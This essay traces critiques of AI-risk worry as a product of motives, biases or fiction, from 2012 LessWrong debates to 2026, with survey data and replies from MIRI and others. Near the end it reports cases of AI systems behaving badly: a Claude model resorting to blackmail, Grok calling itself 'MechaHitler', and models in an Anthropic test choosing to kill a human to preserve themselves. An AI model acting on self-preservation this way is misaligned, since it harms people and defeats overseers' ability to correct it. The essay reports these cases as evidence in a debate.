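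A third commenter argued that most of the alternatives would still require solving the institute's problem. Uploaded or enhanced humans might also improve themselves without limit, and people would soon ask an Oracle how to build something more powerful. Whichever route came first, someone would have to work out what humans value and how a mind can keep its values while it changes itself. This is a reasonable case for the institute's research, but it depends on rapid self-improvement, which Hanson had disputed in his debate with Yudkowsky.

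Commenters also argued about the institute's lack of a roadmap with dates and measurable goals. One sceptic compared this vagueness to that of various failed undertakings, while another commenter compared it to that of the fundamental research that led to thermodynamics and transistors. Both took the outside view but reached opposite conclusions because they chose different comparisons.

### *A belief propagation graph*

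Dai's post also linked to *A belief propagation graph* (2012), by a LessWrong user called Dmytry. It diagrams the influences on people's beliefs about AI risk and gives each a latency, the time it takes to affect the belief. Biases act almost immediately, and the habit of imagining an AI as a kind of person takes somewhat longer. A valid estimate involves so many complex unknowns that, in Dmytry's view, producing one would take about as long as building the AI. People who reject the quicker influences as irrational are then left only with biases that they cannot completely remove.

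Dmytry was particularly suspicious of science fiction. He thought writers had picked the sudden AI catastrophe out of a huge number of possible plots because it made an engaging story. In his view, the idea therefore had many equally plausible rivals, and people had to divide their probability among them all.

In the comments, Dai called the idea of latency promising but advised Dmytry to try it on simpler examples first. He also said that none of the listed biases applied to him, except perhaps fiction. Another user asked whether Dai would still worry about AI if he had studied it in a world without the institute or LessWrong. Dai answered with something he had written in 1997, before either existed. It warned that the Singularity might turn out badly and might even produce something like "the Blight", the malevolent superintelligence in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Dai said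 that Vinge's novels had strongly influenced him. He said he would like to think a dry academic paper would have affected him just as much, but he did not know how to check.

Dai evidently did not get the worry from Yudkowsky's website, so the founder explanation fails in his case, but Dmytry's point about fiction still holds. Dmytry also argued that even a small bias matters when there is hardly any signal. Dai made the same comparison between bias and signal in August, when he doubted that anyone could correct for the critics' biases.

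If Dmytry was right, people who feel sure that AI is safe are no better able to make a valid estimate than people who fear it. He still argued for optimism. An AI could never be certain that its world was not a test, and it would lose little by sparing humanity but could not undo destroying it. Dmytry admitted that this argument was not very rigorous but expected nothing better until someone had built an AI or come close. Dai objected that humanity might survive but get a much smaller share of the universe than a Friendly AI would give it.

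### Dai's later views on motives

Dai did not mention status when he explained himself in 2012, but he later wrote about it often. In *Managing risks while trying to do good*, he argued that almost everyone, including altruists, seeks status, and that people often gain it for trying to do good before anyone can see the results. Altruists therefore want to appear to do good as well as to do it. These aims conflict when a project might cause serious harm, because admitting the risk means admitting the project does less good than it seems to. Dai thought people would tend to play down such risks, perhaps even to themselves. He suggested that organisations appoint someone to manage risk. He also wanted people to reward those who take risks seriously, though he warned that such rewards could easily produce a show of caution instead.

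The commenters on Swartz's post had suggested that people exaggerate the danger from AI to earn respect. Dai thought the wish for respect makes people understate the danger from their own projects. Both could be true of the same person, who might worry too much about AI in general but too little about their own plan to build a safe one.

Dai deleted an example of someone avoiding questions about risk because he did not want to single the person out or damage their relationship. He had spared the other critics for a similar reason in 2012. This is considerate, but it means readers cannot check the explanation against the cases he had in mind.

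In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai listed three beliefs that he thought Yudkowsky had passed on to the field, to its detriment. The first was that the main plan should be to race to build a Friendly AI before someone built an unfriendly one. The second was that decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, was the most important unsolved philosophical problem in AI safety. The third was that academic philosophers were not very good at their jobs, but that AI researchers could solve the necessary problems along the way. Dai said he had argued against the race from the beginning and somewhat against the other two, "but perhaps not hard enough because I personally benefitted from them". He was already interested in decision theory when he found a community that treated it as central and took his ideas seriously.

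This is much closer to Swartz's convenience explanation than anything in the 2012 post, and it gives Yudkowsky the role that Swartz's friend suspected. It is more credible than a guess about a stranger, because Dai was admitting something unflattering about himself. But he used it to explain why he did not object more strongly to certain beliefs about how to make AI safe, and he had begun to worry about AI before he received the benefits.

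Dai expected similar trouble in newer areas, such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power. He thought it likely that at least one of these problems would need a decades-long pause in AI development. He feared that a movement to solve them would attract people whose identities, incomes and status depended on having good solutions, and that this would make it harder to agree on a pause.

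In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai went further and called morality in large part a status game. He added that people generally ignore this because talking about status hurts their own, and because nobody wants to admit to holding a moral view to gain status. He may be right, but this makes the explanation very hard to test. If people would deny such a motive whether or not they had it, neither their denials nor their silence is evidence either way.

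## Outside sceptics and the evidence, 2015 to 2026

After 2012 several other writers attributed worry about AI to the motives or habits of the people who worried. Nothing suggests that any of them got the idea from Swartz. Most were outsiders, but one had run a LessWrong reading group and another had worked for Yudkowsky's institute.

### Dylan Matthews and the computer scientists

In the summer of 2015, Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to a conference at Google on effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Matthews knew the movement for mosquito nets and campaigns against cages for hens, but most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reproduces part of the article he wrote afterwards. He complained that "the computer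 science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research is the best way to save the world. He also thought the movement drew on too narrow a range of people, which gave it "intellectual blinders".

Swartz had suspected people of choosing a cause that required little of them. Matthews described people overrating their profession's usefulness. That could happen even if the research was exhausting and everyone was honest, because people trained in a field tend to notice the problems it can solve.

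One effective altruist replied that critics called people who worried about AI uninformed if they were not computer scientists and self-promoting if they were. The same person noted that Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI before he switched to making it safe, that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had come to AI from philosophy, and that Stuart Russell was already a professor of AI when he began to worry. The complaint about critics is fair, but the biographies do little to answer the charge of self-promotion, because Yudkowsky's switch kept him in the same field and Russell is a computer scientist who recommends computer science research.

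Other effective altruists were friendlier. *Effective altruism is a big tent* called the article well worth reading and took its criticisms seriously. The best-known reply, Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), dealt with the part of the article about whether a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number of future lives should outweigh everything else, and did not discuss motive.

Matthews changed his mind about AI in April 2026, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he had obviously been wrong to dismiss the technology. Three people he had met in 2015 had since become important in the field. Chris Olah had helped found the AI company Anthropic, Amanda Askell was shaping the personality of its model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris had founded Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Matthews traced his mistake partly to his rule of thumb that if AI were such a big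 deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding to it. The German user who asked LessWrong in 2010 why Minsky was not alarmed had relied on much the same rule.

Matthews did not return to the charge of self-interest, and his retraction doesn't refute it. Computer scientists did convince each other that their own field mattered most, and some of them built successful careers on that belief. They also turned out to be right about how much AI would matter. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* pointed out that whether they have made AI any safer is a separate question. Matthews now has interests of his own, since he works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk.

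### The comparison with religion

In a 2016 talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a broader attack, aimed mainly at Bostrom's book of the same name. Like Swartz, he distinguished an inside view from an outside one, and illustrated the difference with visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO is coming. Their case may seem irrefutable after an hour, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so a sensible listener concludes that they belong to a cult.

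Cegłowski suggested several motives. Belief in superintelligence lets committed atheists have a god, one they imagine building themselves, and he counted four ways it promises immortality. It also lets rich men in the technology industry think of themselves as Batman. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun to think about and nobody could test it by experiment. This is close to Swartz's convenience explanation. Cegłowski also gave a status explanation, in which people gain credibility among enthusiasts from outlandish ideas because such ideas show the courage to follow an argument to the end.

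Cegłowski's status explanation is better than the one in the 2012 comments, which would fit any group and any topic. If he is right, the wildest thinkers should be the most respected. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) disputed this. It said that Bostrom reasoned more carefully than Ray Kurzweil and that researchers had taken correspondingly more interest in him. This is only one comparison, and MIRI chose it, but comparisons of this kind can test Cegłowski's explanation.

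MIRI also objected to judging ideas by the people who hold them. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. MIRI argued that a useful argument should work better against false claims than against true ones. If a clown says that 2 + 2 = 5, one can refute the claim by showing that it implies 0 = 1. That reply would fail if the clown said that 2 + 2 = 4, but pointing out that the speaker is a clown would work equally well in either case.

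The Wright brothers example can support either side, though. Someone who had bet against every would-be aviator in history would have won nearly every time. MIRI accepted such a rule where experiments take few resources and missing the rare success does little harm, but objected that missing a real danger of extinction would be disastrous. So the two sides could agree about how often strange predictions come true and still disagree about how much attention they deserve.

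MIRI conceded much of the comparison with string theory, calling the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem". It proposed stating ideas precisely enough for other people to find the mistakes, as Yudkowsky had tried to do with AIXI. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk nearly ten years after it was given.

A more recent comparison with religion concerns method. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that AI trained by current methods would acquire alien goals and, once it was powerful enough, kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, called this argument closer to theology than to science because, they said, the book supports its theories about all-powerful beings with parables and long chains of reasoning, and makes no predictions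 about existing AI that could turn out to be false. But they warned against dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders.

Barnett and colleagues also examined the evidence that the book's online appendix does offer, which includes cases of AI systems behaving badly, such as a Claude model resorting to blackmail and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares took these as signs of alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail and antisemitism are all too human. They added that developers had made each generation of language models easier to control by releasing models, seeing what went wrong and fixing it.

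A commenter answered that an AI does not need alien goals to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish goals would be dangerous too. Another argued that some failures will appear only in very capable systems, so the theory predicts their absence today. That may be true, but it also means that today's systems can't provide evidence against the theory, which was the critics' complaint. The critics had their own stake in the dispute. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and said its opponents expected its work to destroy the world.

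### Two critics from inside

In the 2015 post *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, the organiser of a reading group on Yudkowsky's essays announced they were leaving the site. The post uses asteroids as an example of how to deal with a danger properly. When scientists realised that asteroids were a threat, they listed what they did not know, then built telescopes to track orbits, sent probes and collected meteorites to learn what asteroids are made of, and fired projectiles at high speed to measure the damage. The organiser thought LessWrong had instead drawn firm conclusions about AI from thought experiments.

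Swartz had also contrasted asteroids with AI, but he thought people liked the AI cause because it spared them such work. The organiser blamed the essays for teaching readers to trust thought experiments, a habit that would lead even hard-working ones astray. The organiser still wanted people to study the danger from AI and recommended the Future of Life Institute, which was funding research that seemed more grounded in evidence than MIRI's.

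One commenter replied that nobody can run a controlled trial on universes with and without MIRI, and that people who insist on experiments may end up studying whatever is easy to test. The commenter also pointed out that the argument from asteroids to AI was itself an analogy, a kind of reasoning the post condemned. Another reader argued that choosing which hypothesis to test already means judging it more likely than the alternatives, so thought experiments can't be worthless. The organiser answered that thought experiments can show where to look but are not evidence.

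Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at MIRI, made a narrower argument in "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019) that social and financial pressures were pushing timelines, or estimates of when AI will match human abilities, towards early dates. Some people also kept their reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them might speed up dangerous research, and this made the estimates hard to check.

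Critics in the comments objected to the word "scam" for what might be honest but biased reasoning. One added that most of the people they knew who expected AI soon worked for nonprofits. A reply said that nonprofits and universities gain from alarming news too, because frightened people come to them for advice. Another commenter thought AI researchers faced the opposite pressure, and that well-known ones were telling the public human-level AI was far off partly because they feared a burst of hype would cost the field its funding. When asked about the biases on the other side, Taylor replied that an equally convincing essay about them would not have been possible.

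Later events have favoured the people who predicted early dates. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts began predicting in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent, after a year in which short timelines had gone out of fashion. One participant in the 2019 discussion admitted six years later to having badly underestimated the practical effects of AI, and wrote that the people promoting it had been right about the direction "whatever their incentives". Taylor may well have described the incentives correctly, but they were a poor guide to what would happen.

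### What LessWrong users feared

Swartz and his friend assumed that LessWrong users were unusually worried about AI, but the site's own surveys suggest a more modest level of worry. *2011 Survey Results* covers 1,090 people, and the 2012 survey, held a few months after Swartz's post, had 1,195 responses. Respondents chose the catastrophe they considered most likely. The 2012 survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100.

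| Most feared catastrophe | Votes in 2011 | Votes in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 | 272 |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 160 |
| Nuclear war | 151 | 155 |
| Environmental collapse | 145 | 171 |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 137 |
| Natural pandemic | 89 | 99 |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 49 |
| Asteroid | 46 | 43 |

AI came second in 2011 and third in 2012, and fewer than one in five users chose it in either year. About four times as many users chose AI as chose asteroids, so the friend's contrast was real. The question also somewhat understates concern about AI. A user might think a pandemic more likely but worry more about AI, because the survivors of a pandemic could rebuild.

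When the 2011 survey results came out, one reader took them as bad news for the Singularity Institute, because 38.5 percent of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences but only 16.5 percent put AI first. Another said that if 83.5 percent had put AI first, people would have called it groupthink.

The 2011 data also bear on Yudkowsky's influence. A commenter combined users' karma (their score from other users' votes), their reading of the Sequences and their time on the site into one measure of attachment. More attached users were more likely to name AI. This could be because Yudkowsky's authority won people over, because his arguments did, or because people who already feared AI stayed longer. A survey that followed the same users from the day they joined could have separated these possibilities.

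If Matthews's explanation is right, computer scientists should be more worried about AI than other users are. One user later broke the survey answers down by profession and found that 14.4 percent of those who worked with computers named AI and 23.7 percent named an engineered pandemic. For all users in 2012, the figures were 13.5 and 23 percent. Training in computing therefore made almost no difference among people who already read LessWrong. It may still have affected who came to the site, where computing was by far the most common profession.

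The 2012 survey addressed the sarcastic suggestion about physics from the replies to Swartz by asking respondents whether they could solve the Schrödinger equation. The 175 people who said they could gave the many-worlds interpretation an average probability of 54.3 percent, against 51.3 percent for those who could not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. (The 56.5 percent from 2011 was also an average probability, not the share of users who agreed.) If people accepted many worlds only because they could not follow the physics, those who could follow it should have been more doubtful.

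### AI researchers and forecasters

Founder influence is a weaker explanation for worry among people who never read LessWrong. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 that asked about the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. People in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave figures of around 20 percent, and those in ordinary technical research around 7 percent. Swartz might have expected theorists to worry more than people who built things. But the gap could also arise because people who already fear AI have a reason to take up the philosophy of AI.

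Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a much larger survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15 percent of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The low response rate could have biased the results, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its future.

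By the 2020s many specialists took the danger seriously, which the German user could not say in 2010. This does not rule out social causes. Researchers read the same news and go to the same conferences, and believing their work could end the world makes it seem important. They also have a reason to play the danger down, since governments might respond to it by restricting their work, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

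For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the subject for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' went from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The gap remained large, which suggests that the two sides did not disagree mainly because each had heard only the arguments that suited it.

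The worried group and the sceptics were closer on the distant future. Their median estimates of the probability of a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years were 40 percent and 30 percent, respectively. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly AI could change the world. People's expectations about that differ with their general view of history, and neither a few weeks of debate nor a theory about the other side's motives will easily change them.

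### Swartz's premises in 2026

Swartz's suspicion depended on the claims that people could work on Friendly AI without confronting reality and without giving up anything they cared about. MIRI still admitted to something like the first in 2017, but that claim is no longer true of the field.

One case in Yudkowsky and Soares's appendix comes from an experiment by Anthropic. Barnett and colleagues report that several AI models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic had made up. The experiment tested real models, which might have behaved well, whereas nobody could build AIXI to test Yudkowsky's old argument that it would kill people.

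A commenter on the essay complained that people dismiss such results because the setting is artificial, when the aim is only to show that the behaviour is plausible. That is a fair defence, though an invented scenario gives little idea of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The experiment also needed capable models. In that respect it is closer to the approach of Goertzel, who wanted to build early systems and study their behaviour, than to that of the institute's theorists.

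The claim about personal sacrifice is harder to judge. Matthews wrote that Olah, Askell and Shlegeris had made "a really heavy personal bet" by giving most of their careers to AI. In 2015 Askell was working on a doctorate in philosophy and Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal. Both changed direction for a technology that might have failed, a risk that Swartz's armchair rationalists did not take.

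These three are not a fair sample, however. Matthews picked people whose bets had turned out well, and Olah was already working on AI at Google when they met. A proper test would count everyone who took up the cause, including those who only discussed it online and gave up nothing for it.

In 2012 hardly anyone had money at stake in the argument. Anthropic now sells the technology it warns about, and may win customers and goodwill from regulators by appearing careful. Mechanize's founders, who dismiss the warnings, would lose business if governments acted on them.
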